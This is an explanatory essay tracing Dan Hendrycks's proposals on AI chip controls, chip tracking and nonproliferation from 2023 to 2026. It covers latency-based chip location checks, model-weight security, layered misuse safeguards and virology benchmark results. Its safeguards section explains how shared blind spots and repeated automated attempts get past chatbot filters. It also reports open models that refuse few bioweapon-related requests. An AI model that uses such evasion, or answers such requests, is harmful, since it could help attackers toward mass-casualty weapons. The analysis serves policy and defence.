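# Dan Hendrycks on AI chip controls and AI nonproliferation, 2023 to 2026

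## From restricting dangerous models to tracking chips, 2023 to 2024

Dan Hendrycks is an American machine-learning researcher who directs the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. He first became known for his technical work on GELU, a mathematical function used in many large neural networks, and MMLU, for years one of the most cited tests of language models. In May 2023 CAIS published a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Hendrycks has also advised xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers. A sister organisation, the CAIS Action Fund, lobbies for legislation.

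Much of Hendrycks's policy writing concerns who should be able to get powerful AI and the means to build it. In 2023 his proposals dealt mostly with AI systems. By late 2024 he was talking about chips, and in 2025 he, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI's Alexandr Wang published a plan for governments to track AI chips as they track enriched uranium.

### Chips, compute and the 2022 controls

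Developers build AI systems from data, algorithms and compute, as BlueDot Impact's *How could governments help positively influence the trajectory of powerful AI?* explains. Compute is processing power, and it comes mostly from AI chips, which are high-end processors, such as Nvidia's H100, that companies install by the tens of thousands in datacentres. Anyone with access to a data set or an algorithm can copy it at almost no cost, which isn't possible with a chip. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, and a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures them.

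That difference underlies "compute governance", the idea that governments can steer AI by controlling its hardware. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a long paper, bases the idea on four properties of compute: it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and its supply chain is concentrated. In GovAI's shorter account, *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, "detectable" means that nobody can buy or run tens of thousands of advanced chips without attracting attention. "Excludable" means that a government can give chips to some users and withhold them from others.

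On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, began to require licences for selling the most powerful AI chips to China. It also restricted the equipment for making advanced chips. Nvidia then designed slightly weaker chips for Chinese buyers, and a year later BIS tightened the rules to cover those too. Licensing sales did not let BIS track where chips went afterwards, and much of what Hendrycks later proposed was meant to fill that gap.

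### The 2023 overview

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, sorted the dangers of AI into malicious use, racing between countries or companies, accidents inside organisations, and AIs that escape human control. They wrote the paper for a general audience and posted it in June 2023. The current revision dates from September 2023 or later.

Hendrycks and his co-authors begin their case for restricting access with the number of people who could cause a pandemic. One person or group is enough to release a pathogen, and they cite an estimate that 30,000 people already have the talent, training and equipment to make a new one. They treat the chance of an engineered pandemic as proportional to that number, which AI assistants could raise by orders of magnitude. They also describe how researchers in 2022 changed a drug-discovery program to reward toxicity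 instead of penalising it, and within six hours had 40,000 candidate chemical weapons. Strict proportionality is surely too simple, since a novice with good instructions still needs a laboratory and most experts have no wish to kill anyone, but the argument for keeping some capabilities out of general circulation doesn't depend on it.

The paper recommends extra scrutiny and access controls for AIs with biological capabilities. Developers of general-purpose systems should look for ways to remove biological data from the training set or remove the capability afterwards. Providers should offer dangerous capabilities only through cloud services, and only after checking who the customer is, known as know-your-customer (KYC) screening. Before letting anyone download a model, a developer should have to show that it poses minimal risk of catastrophic harm. Companies should also be legally liable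 for what their AIs do. The paper describes one version, strict liability, in which a company pays for damage whether or not it was careless, giving it a reason to buy insurance and charge prices that reflect the risk.

Hendrycks and colleagues give hardware one sentence in this list. After cloud access and customer screening, they add that "hardware, firmware, or export controls" could limit access to computational resources. (Firmware is the low-level software built into a chip.) They do not say which chips, which buyers, or who would do the checking, and they do not mention the controls that BIS had imposed the previous October. The Center for AI Safety also treats this as a minor point in its summary of the paper, writing that compute monitoring or export controls "could further limit access to dangerous capabilities".

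The paper returns to compute in its section on runaway AIs, where it proposes an international off-switch that the US, the UK and China would build together. It notes that this would require more monitoring of AI development, including KYC systems. It also proposes making cloud companies legally liable for dangerous AI agents on their machines, to give them a motive to find such agents and shut them off.

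In an appendix of questions and answers, Hendrycks and colleagues address the objection that slowing AI down would take an invasive global surveillance regime. They reply that AI development depends on high-end chips that governments could monitor and track "much like uranium", and that the cost of frontier systems is rising so fast that few actors can afford enough of them. Governments could therefore watch the chips instead of watching everybody. The comparison behind the 2025 plan was thus already in print in 2023, but it was used then to show that the world could manage the pace of AI development at all, not to argue for keeping chips from a particular country.

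The paper hardly discusses racing in terms of denial. Its central example is a military leader who accepts a 10 percent chance of human extinction because the alternative looks like a 99 percent chance of losing a war. Each side can reason this way, which puts everyone in more danger. Taking away a rival's chips would do little to change that reasoning, since the rival would be at least as afraid of losing. The paper therefore proposes safety regulation, international agreements with verification and enforcement, human control over nuclear launch decisions, and possibly a joint public project modeled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. The three authors thought that failure to coordinate and stop the races was the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe.

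They also worried about their own remedy, because if governments keep powerful AI in the hands of a trusted few, those few may use it to entrench themselves. The paper warns that an overreaction to terrorism could lead to a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove. It recommends strong checks on whoever controls the systems and no more monitoring than the risk requires.

### The textbook and SB 1047

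Hendrycks's 2024 textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, has a separate section on compute in its governance chapter. The section's main argument, as given in the review questions on the book's *Compute Governance* web page, is that whoever restricts access to compute can control which AIs people create and use, and that chips are easier to track, restrict and measure than data or algorithms. Measurement matters because regulators need a threshold for their rules, such as the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

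The chapter then considers the political effects of controlling chips. Hendrycks writes that if the US controlled all the compute needed to produce AIs, it could set rules for the whole world by withholding chips from anyone who broke them. A small group of cautious countries that controlled production could do the same without winning over the rest. He also suggests that chips could help rivals reach agreements. If mechanisms on the chip could reliably show that the other side was keeping its word, countries might sign treaties that they would otherwise distrust. The book leaves open both possibilities, using chips to shut rivals out and using them to make deals.

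Export controls appear under the heading "Not Falling Behind", as one of several options for cases where cooperation fails. The argument that they would be effective is that a country under controls would find it very hard to make the most advanced chips by itself, and that the supply chain is so concentrated that the controls might work without global consent. This discussion follows a list of warnings that policies that advance one country's lead at another's expense may rest on wrong guesses about which states will be careful, provoke countermeasures, make later cooperation harder, and tempt everyone to skimp on safety.

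He also doubted that nonproliferation would be enough for military AI. Extra nuclear weapons add little to the security of a country that already has plenty. But if more investment keeps making AI more capable, the countries that already have advanced AI will go on competing, even if nonproliferation stops others from joining them.

The same ideas reached the California legislature in February 2024, when State Senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047, which would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest AI models. The CAIS Action Fund co-sponsored the bill, which in California means that an outside group formally backs a bill and often helps to draft it. Podcast host Nathan Labenz, introducing Hendrycks on The Cognitive Revolution's *GELU, MMLU, & X-Risk Defense in Depth, with the Great Dan Hendrycks*, said he had become somewhat famous for developing and advocating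 for the bill.

The final text covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. It also put duties on anyone operating a large computing cluster, which it defined as a networked set of machines able to perform at least 10^20 operations per second and usable for training AI. When a customer used enough compute to train a covered model, the operator had to:

- record the customer's identity, means of payment and business purpose;
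- assess whether the customer meant to train such a model;
- keep records of access to the cluster;
- be able to shut down promptly whatever that customer was training or running.

This is similar to the customer screening and cloud off-switch in the 2023 overview, but written in statutory language. It covered the use of chips inside a datacentre, but not their sale or movement.

The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Newsom objected that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. His objection is fair against compute thresholds in general, and the overview's drug-discovery example supports it, because that program was far smaller than a frontier model. The bill's defenders could answer that the broadest capabilities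 arrive first in the most expensive systems. That is true, but a different rule would still have to cover small, specialised models.

### Chip controls and China in the 2024 interview

Hendrycks discussed chips and China most fully in that podcast interview. The transcript is undated, but he and Labenz recorded the interview the day after CAIS released a forecasting bot, so it dates from September 2024.

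He told Labenz that compute was, to a first approximation, the main factor behind AI progress, and this view underlay his interest in chips. He said that when his team plotted the benchmark scores of open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) against the compute that went into them, the correlation was roughly 95 percent. This correlation cannot separate the effect of compute from that of data, since developers usually increase both together, and he named data as the roadblock that worried him most. Still, if he was right that the labs had few important secret methods, access to chips would largely determine who could build the strongest systems.

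Labenz raised two objections to the chip ban. China, cut off from American chips, might take a more reckless approach to keep up with a fraction of the compute, and the two countries would understand each other less if they built different kinds of AI. Hendrycks said he generally favoured export controls, but that they could also backfire because they gave China an early reason to build its own chip industry. If China later invaded Taiwan, TSMC would probably stop working, and the West would fall behind while China kept making its own chips. He called the balance "a little unclear" but still thought the controls were a reasonable move.

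Hendrycks put the chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan this decade at around 30 percent, citing human forecasters and his centre's bot. He also thought that China might have more reason to invade if it saw the US pulling ahead in AI. He made these points separately, but together they are more troubling than he acknowledged, because export controls are meant to keep the US ahead. If a growing American lead makes an invasion more likely, successful controls raise the odds of the event in which they do the most harm.

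Hendrycks suggested that if the US government wanted to spend money on AI, it could subsidise domestic chip plants instead of giving the money to the big AI companies. He said the idea had occurred to him only the week before. He liked it because its value did not depend on how soon powerful AI would arrive. He thought compute would provide a direct advantage if progress was fast, and that if it was slow, a country's economy would depend largely on how many AI systems it could run, and how quickly.

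Two other proposals concerned chips after their sale. One was a chip registry, and the other was a form of geofencing, in which basic built-in features would help verify whether a chip was in a country that was supposed to have it. If a chip was in Iran or North Korea, Hendrycks said, "maybe it shouldn't be functional". He expected geofencing to be more contentious. Neither country was a serious competitor in AI, so geofencing as he described it was a measure against pariah states, unlike the October 2022 controls, which were aimed at a great power.

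Hendrycks said coordination with China would not be tractable without a catastrophe, a very convincing near miss, or strong signs that AIs were trying to destroy people, because scenarios on paper did not move institutions. Until then, he thought an alliance of Western countries was more plausible. His main reply to the charge that export controls had wrecked the chance of a deal with China was that a deal had already been unlikely, since American officials had not even wanted China at Britain's AI safety summit. He also did not want an open race with China. One option he thought the US would regret more was for the military to lock up the country's AI projects, move them to the desert and try to poach Chinese staff. He left open the possibility of a treaty to verify how chips were used, and suggested that closer work with Chinese scientists might repair some of the damage the controls had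 done.

The largest change from the 2023 overview was in China's role. Hendrycks had wanted China to help build the off-switch, but a year later he was planning on the assumption that it would not cooperate. Chips, once a minor part of his proposals, were now central, and he discussed them in terms of national advantage as well as catastrophe. Much else stayed the same. Since 2023 he had wanted sellers to know their customers and had thought chips could be tracked, and he had never presented restriction as being without drawbacks. In the autumn of 2024 he still lacked a mechanism. He had not said who would keep the registry, how a chip's location would be verified, or what would happen to the chips already sold.

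## The 2025 plan to track AI chips like enriched uranium

In March 2025, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy*, which supplied much of the missing mechanism. The strategy's three parts are deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness.

Deterrence is meant for great powers. The three authors expect that if one state seemed close to building a superintelligence, an AI far better than human experts at nearly every intellectual task, its rivals would sabotage the project. The sabotage could range from cyberattacks on a training run to physical damage to a datacentre. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and hope the threat will stop states from trying. Competitiveness covers how a country stays strong in the meantime, for example by making AI chips and drones at home instead of depending on Taiwan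 and other foreign suppliers.

Deterrence works on an opponent who has something to lose and whom the other side can find. Rogue actors, the plan's term for terrorist groups and small pariah states, may not meet those conditions, so the plan uses nonproliferation to limit what they are able to do. This reasoning fits terrorists better than pariah states. North Korea has territory and leaders who want to survive, and its enemies have deterred it from a major war for decades. Hendrycks seemed to have mostly terrorists in mind. In Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja's *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (2025), a podcast episode, he described rogue actors as terrorists, or as actors who lack prudence or an instinct for self-preservation.

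The nonproliferation programme combines compute security, protection for model weights and safeguards against misuse. Compute security means knowing where high-end AI chips are and stopping smugglers from moving them.

### The argument for controlling chips

The case for compute security depends on three claims: computing power largely determines what an AI can do, chips are physical objects that only a few companies can make, and governments have controlled dangerous inputs before, namely fissile material and chemical weapon precursors.

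To support the claim about capability, the authors cite a correlation of more than 95 percent between training compute and model performance. Hendrycks had used a similar figure in 2024, and the same caveat about data applies, but later evidence is consistent with the claim. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, describes progress as "dominated by scale" and estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020.

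But the plan also needs dangerous capabilities to keep requiring a lot of compute, and the evidence is against that. In her reply to the paper, *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner wrote that the cost of training the best model keeps rising, but the cost of matching a given level of performance falls quickly once somebody has reached it. A terrorist needs only a model good enough to help a novice engineer smallpox. Toner compares this to the amount of uranium needed for a bomb shrinking over time. Inspectors could at first watch the big enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium.

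The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the compute needed to reach the same performance falls roughly two- to sixfold a year. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, gives a range of threefold to sixtyfold. Suppose a developer needs 100,000 chips to train a model with some dangerous skill. Before eight chips, about one server's worth, could do it in the same time, the compute requirement would have to fall 12,500-fold. That would take between eight and nine years at threefold a year, a little over five at sixfold, and a little over two at sixtyfold. Epoch AI estimates that chip performance per dollar has also risen by 49 percent a year since 2023. If that continues, the threefold case shortens to about six years for a buyer with a fixed budget.

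The sixtyfold figure is probably too high for this purpose. It comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, where one commenter objected that the result depends heavily on a few models, such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Their developers are widely thought to have made up for inefficient methods by using more compute, which makes the next models look much more efficient by comparison. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) also finds that many efficiency gains appear only at large scale and have helped big developers more than small ones. This favors the plan, because a group with eight chips might have to wait longer than my rough estimate implies.

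A terrorist also doesn't have to train a model. Barnett notes that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a handful to run, so anyone who can download or steal a dangerous model needs very little hardware. Hendrycks's best answer is his warning, in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Defense, Tech Leaders Warn AI Could Unleash A New Cold War*, that attackers could run 100,000 hacking AIs at once against critical infrastructure, where today they might have a few decent hackers. An attack on that scale would take a lot of chips, and tracking them could help. Tracking would help much less against an attack with a pathogen, for which one AI tutor may be enough.

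Toner would therefore use restrictions to give governments time to prepare vaccines, stockpile protective equipment and repair weak computer systems. She calls the period between a capability's first appearance and its general spread an "adaptation buffer". She also thinks export controls are much more realistic as a way to limit how many players can build the huge clusters used for frontier training. Those players are rich companies and great powers, but the nonproliferation chapter is supposed to deal with other actors.

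The claim about supply is stronger. Barnett judges that new high-end chips would be considerably easier to track than those already sold, because so few factories make them. The chips already sold also matter less each year. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, chips sold before a given date would provide about 40 percent of total computing power a year later and 16 percent after two years. A registry that started late could still cover most of the world's AI compute fairly soon, though the untracked chips might be enough for a dangerous project.

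Horowitz and Kahn (2025) criticized the uranium comparison in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, published in the online magazine AI Frontiers in June 2025. They argue that AI has far more uses than nuclear technology, that it has no input as easy to withhold as plutonium or enriched uranium, and that its strategic value rises gradually, whereas a country either has a nuclear weapon or doesn't. They write that chips are the nearest equivalent to uranium, but that smugglers have already taken advanced Nvidia chips to China and Chinese firms may in time learn to make their own.

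The smuggling shows that chips get past the existing controls. It is weaker evidence against the tracking system that Hendrycks and his co-authors propose. The prospect of Chinese substitutes is harder to answer, because a registry of American chips would not include them. The objection that AI's value comes in degrees applies mainly to denying chips to a great power, which can do a great deal with slightly worse AI. It applies less to whether a model can guide a novice through making a virus, which is closer to a yes-or-no question.

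AI's range of uses causes a more practical difficulty. According to a 2024 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, bombs and large AI models both need finite physical inputs, but AI has nothing like the sharp division between civil and military nuclear programmes. Reactor fuel is usually a few percent uranium-235 and weapons material around 90 percent, a difference an inspector can measure. But the same chip can run a customer-service bot or plan a cyberattack, so an inspector who knows where it is still can't tell how it is being used.

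The history of nuclear and chemical weapons supports the plan, but less strongly than its authors want. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* says only nine states have nuclear weapons mainly because many governments considered the drawbacks and decided against a bomb. Controls on material slowed determined countries without reliably stopping them. The record on terrorism supports the plan better, since no terrorist group has built a nuclear weapon. But the cult Aum Shinrikyo made sarin, a chemical weapon, and killed 13 people with it on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

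### What would happen to a chip

Under the plan, a company that wanted to export high-end chips would need a licence naming the recipient. A buyer who later resold or moved the chips would have to notify the authorities, so that they could be tracked after the first sale. Officials would conduct end-use inspections at datacentres to check that the chips were at their recorded locations, and tamper-evident cameras would monitor the sites around the clock. Somebody would also have to verify that broken or obsolete chips had been decommissioned, because otherwise an owner could write off working chips as scrap and sell them. The plan also calls for stronger enforcement and larger penalties.

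The remaining measures are in the chip:

- Geolocation would let a chip provide evidence of where it is, and geofencing would stop it from working in a forbidden place.
- Periodic authorization would make the chip depend on a fresh cryptographic permit, a message that only the issuer can sign. Without a new permit, a stolen chip would eventually stop working.
- Networking limits would let a chip connect only to approved partners, which would make it hard to assemble smuggled chips into a large training cluster.
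- Tamper resistance would protect all of these features from someone who opened the chip or replaced its firmware.

Hendrycks said that firmware updates could deliver some of this without an expensive redesign. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a technical report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), supports his claim on location, finding that Nvidia's and AMD's chips already contain security modules that could probably verify it. But an update only works if the chip's owner installs it, and a smuggler has good reason to refuse. The features would be much more useful on new chips shipped with them switched on.

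The three authors think a skilled adversary who has a chip may be able to bypass its built-in protections, which is a reason to keep the inspectors and cameras. Together, these measures should make smuggling slower, more expensive and easier to detect, which may be enough against a small group.

### Finding a chip by timing its replies

GPS is a poor way to locate a chip that somebody is trying to hide. Its signals often don't reach inside a datacentre, and IAPS describes a demonstration in which researchers faked them with about $200 of equipment. Timing is harder to fake, because no signal travels faster than light.

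Suppose a chip is licensed for use in Singapore. A trusted server there, called a landmark, sends the chip a random challenge. The chip signs it with a secret key and returns it, and the server times the exchange. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. If the reply comes back after 4 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 2 milliseconds going each way, so the chip must be within 400 km of the server. A reply from a chip in Beijing, about 4,500 km away, would take at least 45 milliseconds, even if the chip signed the challenge instantly.

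A smuggler in Beijing can delay a chip's reply but cannot make it arrive faster than fibre allows. A delay only enlarges the area where the chip might be, until the landmark can no longer confirm its location. A radio or laser link could be faster than fibre, since light in a vacuum covers about 300 km per millisecond. Even then, the 4-millisecond reply would have to come from within 600 km, and the round trip to Beijing would take 30 milliseconds.

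IAPS tried the method on real network timings between Japanese and Chinese cities. A signal from Tokyo took 4.665 milliseconds to reach Osaka, which put the chip within 933 km and ruled out China. A signal from Shanghai took 24.24 milliseconds, which gave a limit of 4,848 km. Shanghai is much closer to Osaka than that, but internet traffic rarely takes the shortest route. Replies between Seoul and Shanghai take about as long on average as those between Seoul and Bratislava, which is roughly nine times as far away. A fast reply can therefore show that a chip is not in China, but a slow one is only a reason to investigate.

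The method is weakest near borders. Kaliningrad in Russia, for example, is about 100 km from Gdansk in Poland. Private fibre lines avoid ordinary congestion and detours, so they can make a chip look nearer to a landmark than usual internet timings would suggest. The method also depends entirely on the secret key. If a smuggler could copy the key out of the chip, a cheap computer left in Singapore could answer in the chip's place. IAPS estimates that several dozen landmarks would cover the world and that the system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

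IAPS expects location checks to deter companies that fear exposure much more than they deter rogue states, which may not care about being caught. But the rogue actors the plan targets usually have to buy through an intermediary. A reseller in Singapore or Dubai has a business to lose, so the checks could deter it even if they don't deter the final customer.

### Terrorists or China?

When Hendrycks announced the paper online, he distinguished denying compute to terrorists from preventing powerful states from getting or using it. He thought the latter was worth considering, but said the paper focused on rogue states and non-state actors. He told the Daily Caller News Foundation much the same, adding that the US might even want to coordinate with China on nonproliferation. He also said that cutting China off from chips might encourage an invasion of Taiwan, a connection he had not made in 2024.

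The paper is less consistent. Its example of smuggling involves chips that go to Singapore and end up in China, which is a great power by the paper's definition. A figure on competitiveness also lists export controls, so the same policy serves both to keep chips from terrorists and to keep a country ahead of its rivals. In Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective* interview, Hendrycks defined compute security as making sure that chips go to "legitimate actors for legitimate purposes", and American law already treats many Chinese buyers as illegitimate. Landmark servers that can detect whether a chip is in Singapore or Pyongyang can also detect whether it is in Shanghai. Whatever the paper's aim, tracking would help BIS enforce whichever export rules were in force, and since 2022 the most important of those have concerned China.

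Hendrycks argues for Chinese cooperation on the grounds that a powerful state wants to know where its own dangerous material is, and wants its rivals to know where theirs is too. The precedent is the Nunn–Lugar programme, under which the US, from 1991, paid to secure and dismantle Soviet nuclear weapons. The US did this for its own safety, because a warhead stolen from a Russian depot could have ended up anywhere. By the same reasoning, the US should welcome China keeping careful track of its chips, and China does not want terrorists to be able to cause a pandemic.

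Frazier, the podcast's host, asked whether China might instead let armed groups in the Middle East have advanced AI, to draw the US into a war there. Hendrycks replied that China would be very vulnerable to bioweapons, and that a state would struggle to hand over some advanced capabilities while holding back others. His argument is convincing for biology, but he was less sure about other capabilities. States have often armed proxies with conventional weapons, and they could well give them cyberattack tools too.

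The larger problem with the Nunn–Lugar comparison is that the Americans were helping Russia guard material that everyone agreed was Russia's. Many of the chips that the US would use a registry to find in China are there in violation of American law, and China benefits from having them. Beijing may well want to count them, but it has little reason to share the count with BIS, and even less to accept chips that need a permit from an American company to keep running. Barnett adds that states may refuse to register chips in sensitive military datacentres, which is probably as true of the US as of China.

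If Horowitz and Kahn are right that Chinese firms can catch up, the plan will still need China's help. American licences and firmware cannot cover chips designed and made in China, so Beijing would have to keep them from terrorists. Washington will find it harder to ask for that help the more it uses tracking to hold China back.

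## Keeping model weights and dangerous capabilities from rogue actors

A chip registry does little to stop someone who already has a trained model, since running a model takes far less hardware than training it. The nonproliferation chapter of *Superintelligence Strategy* therefore also covers information security, which protects model weights and research ideas from theft or leaks, and AI security, which consists of safeguards that stop people from using an AI system for catastrophic harm.

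### Protecting the weights

Anyone who holds a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can run the model without the developer's knowledge and train its safeguards out. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want AI companies to be able to keep weights from a well-funded terrorist group or an employee who would leak them on principle, but they don't ask companies to hold off a superpower's intelligence agencies.

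They argue that closing every route for espionage could take years of extreme focus and make American AI less competitive. Chinese citizens make up at least a tenth of the research staff at most American AI companies, and many of their colleagues might also fail a government background check. If the companies dismissed all these people, other countries would gain their skills. The remaining staff would have to move to an isolated site. Rivals might see the move as an attempt to build superintelligence first, and they might try to sabotage it.

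The measures they do recommend are fairly ordinary. Companies would require multi-factor authentication, give staff access to weights only if they needed it for their work, and close the blinds during internal presentations. Governments would help vet applicants, require companies to let friendly hackers test their defences, and pass on intelligence about how real attackers operate. A company could also announce, truthfully or not, that it had hidden backdoors in its weights, so that a thief could never trust them.

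North Korea doesn't fit this standard well. It is a rogue actor by the plan's definition, and the three authors mention that it has stolen billions through hacking. Security that stops a terrorist group may not be enough against North Korea's hackers, so companies would probably need stronger security than the plan suggests.

Hendrycks and his coauthors worry less about a rival superpower stealing weights than about somebody publishing them. A government that steals a model can keep it secret, and has reason to, since a pandemic could kill its own people too. If a company posts the same model online, terrorists can download it and nobody can recall the copies. But theft by a state is the smaller danger only while the state keeps the secret. It could pass what it learned to a domestic company that publishes its models, and Chinese companies publish many of the best ones.

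The plan therefore proposes an international ban on releasing the weights of models above certain capability thresholds, such as a model equivalent to an expert virologist. Biology is the natural place to start because pathogens reproduce by themselves and the Biological Weapons Convention is a precedent for an agreement. Hendrycks and his co-authors accept that open-weight models have clear benefits, including for safety research, and do not oppose them in general, but want developers to weigh the downsides before each release.

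### Safeguards in layers

While the weights stay on a company's servers, the company can control what its customers get from the model. Suppose someone asks a chatbot for help in making a virus more contagious. Under know-your-customer (KYC) screening, a new anonymous account would have no access to expert virology, while a virologist who had shown a legitimate need could get it. An input filter then scans the question. The model has been trained to refuse such requests, so it should decline. If it starts to answer anyway, a circuit breaker inside the model can interrupt it when its internal processing looks like weapons work. An output filter checks any text the model produces. The company also monitors for suspicious patterns over many requests and can close the account.

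None of these layers is reliable alone. But if four of them each stop 90 percent of dangerous requests and fail independently, only 1 in 10,000 (0.1⁴) gets past all four. The authors call this the Swiss cheese model, because a hole in one slice usually has solid cheese behind it.

However, the layers often share weaknesses. Developers may train the filters and the model on similar examples, so a disguise that gets past one layer can get past the rest. If 1 percent of dangerous requests use a disguise that gets past every layer, the overall success rate will be about 1 percent, a hundred times the rate in the first calculation. Adding a fifth layer with the same weakness would do little to lower it.

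Attackers can also try repeatedly. If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, an attacker who makes 10,000 independent attempts has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The plan cites systems that resisted tens of thousands of attempts before any success, which is impressive against a person typing prompts but less so against a program that writes its own attacks. KYC and monitoring help by limiting the number of attempts. If the company closes the account after 20 attempts and the attacker can't open another, the chance of success falls to 0.2 percent. Identity checks also fail for different reasons than text filters, since clever wording won't get anyone past them.

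Hendrycks and his coauthors want governments to run mandatory tests of these safeguards. Much of what is known about weapons of mass destruction is classified, so a company can't easily judge whether its model would help a novice build one.

They don't want governments to license AI developers as they license nuclear plants, because good practice changes every year and most agencies lack the expertise to keep up. They propose instead that the law presume a developer was partly responsible if somebody used its AI to cause great harm. That is milder than the strict liability in the 2023 overview, but it would still give companies a reason to improve their safeguards without waiting for a regulator. The incentive is weakest for the worst disasters, since a pandemic could do far more damage than any AI company could pay for. An American court would also have trouble collecting from a foreign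 developer that had put its weights online.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

The case for restricting AI virology capabilities depends partly on how capable models already are. In April 2025, CAIS and the biosecurity group SecureBio published the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which Hendrycks co-authored. *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) explained the test and its implications in AI Frontiers.

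Fifty-seven virologists helped develop the test's 322 multiple-choice questions, many of which include images. The questions are about what goes wrong in practical laboratory work, and many came from problems the virologists had met in their own experiments. The test's designers tried to make the answers hard to find with a search engine. For the human baseline, experts answered questions from their own subfields, excluding any they had written or reviewed.

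GPT-4o did better than 53 percent of the experts, Gemini 1.5 Pro better than 67 percent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet better than 75 percent, o1 better than 89 percent and o3 better than 95 percent. Hendrycks told TIME (*AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears*) that earlier models had a lot of theoretical knowledge but little practical knowledge, and that this was changing.

Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that a few hundred virologists from top programmes have these skills today, and that giving them to hundreds of millions of chatbot users would raise the chance of a deliberate release by orders of magnitude. Like the similar argument in 2023, this does not account for how much a novice still needs besides advice. They do concede that no freely available model could make and release a lethal virus for a user with no expertise. They propose the two-tier access described above, in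 which filters are on by default and real researchers can have them removed.

xAI, which Hendrycks has advised, added safeguards to its systems because of the test, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #52*.

### Did developers cross the red line?

By the VCT's measure, they did. In November 2026 the AI developer Reflection released its first open-weight model, Beam, and compared it with 12 other open models. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives scores on the 107 text-only questions in a revised version of the VCT:

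| | Share of questions fully correct |
|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai, China) | 56.4% |
| Beam (Reflection, US) | 52.0% |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot, China) | 50.5% |
| Human experts | 21.1% |

The experts' score is less poor than it looks, because an answer counts only if it picks out every correct statement and no incorrect one from a list of four to ten. A list of ten allows 1,024 possible selections, so guessing rarely works. These figures are not directly comparable with the 2025 percentiles, because the question set is new and leaves out image questions. But the gap between models and experts is large, and on a separate test about human pathogens of biosecurity concern, all 13 models beat the expert reference score.

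Most of these models also fail to refuse most high-risk biology requests. Reflection gave them 398 requests that they should decline. Beam refused 64.6 percent, and ten of the 13 models refused less than 36 percent. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the dual-use biology tasks in an evaluation by the nonprofit SaferAI. Even a model that refused everything would only delay a skilled user, who could download the weights and train the refusals away.

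A model that answers questions well may not be able to help a novice make a virus, and Reflection has some evidence of this. It recruited 20 people without a scientific education, gave half of them Beam and half Kimi K3, and allowed them five hours to write a laboratory plan for reconstructing a historical pandemic virus. An expert graded the plans and gave zero to nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users. Reflection concluded that neither model gave novices material help.

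That conclusion is stronger than the trial supports. There was no comparison group without AI, five hours is a short time, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. One Kimi user scored 56 points, about 85 percent of that group's total. Reflection treats this person as an outlier, which is reasonable when comparing averages, but averages matter less for terrorism because one capable person may be enough to carry out an attack.

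Whether developers have crossed the red line depends on what "expert-level" means, which the plan never defines. Hendrycks and Hiscott call the VCT a reasonable proxy for useful virological ability, and on that reading several companies in China and the US have crossed it. If crossing the line requires a model that can guide a novice through the whole process, these results don't show that anyone has. A ban would need a test that governments agreed on in advance.

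It would also need a fixed baseline. Reflection judged Beam acceptable because it added little risk beyond that of comparable open models. Each developer can make the same argument about the models released before its own, and every release then raises the baseline for the next. Capabilities could rise a long way without any single company making a material difference. A red line is supposed to prevent this, but governments have shown little interest in setting one. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which favours open models, notes that Washington debated a ban over the summer and decided against it.

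### How much time restrictions buy

Safeguards on closed models keep a capability from the public only until an open model matches it. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up how long ago a publicly available closed model had first reached each open model's benchmark score. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177.

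The gap in hacking is somewhat wider. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months in October. Earlier in the year, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The two organisations use different tests, so the later figure doesn't mean the gap has grown again.

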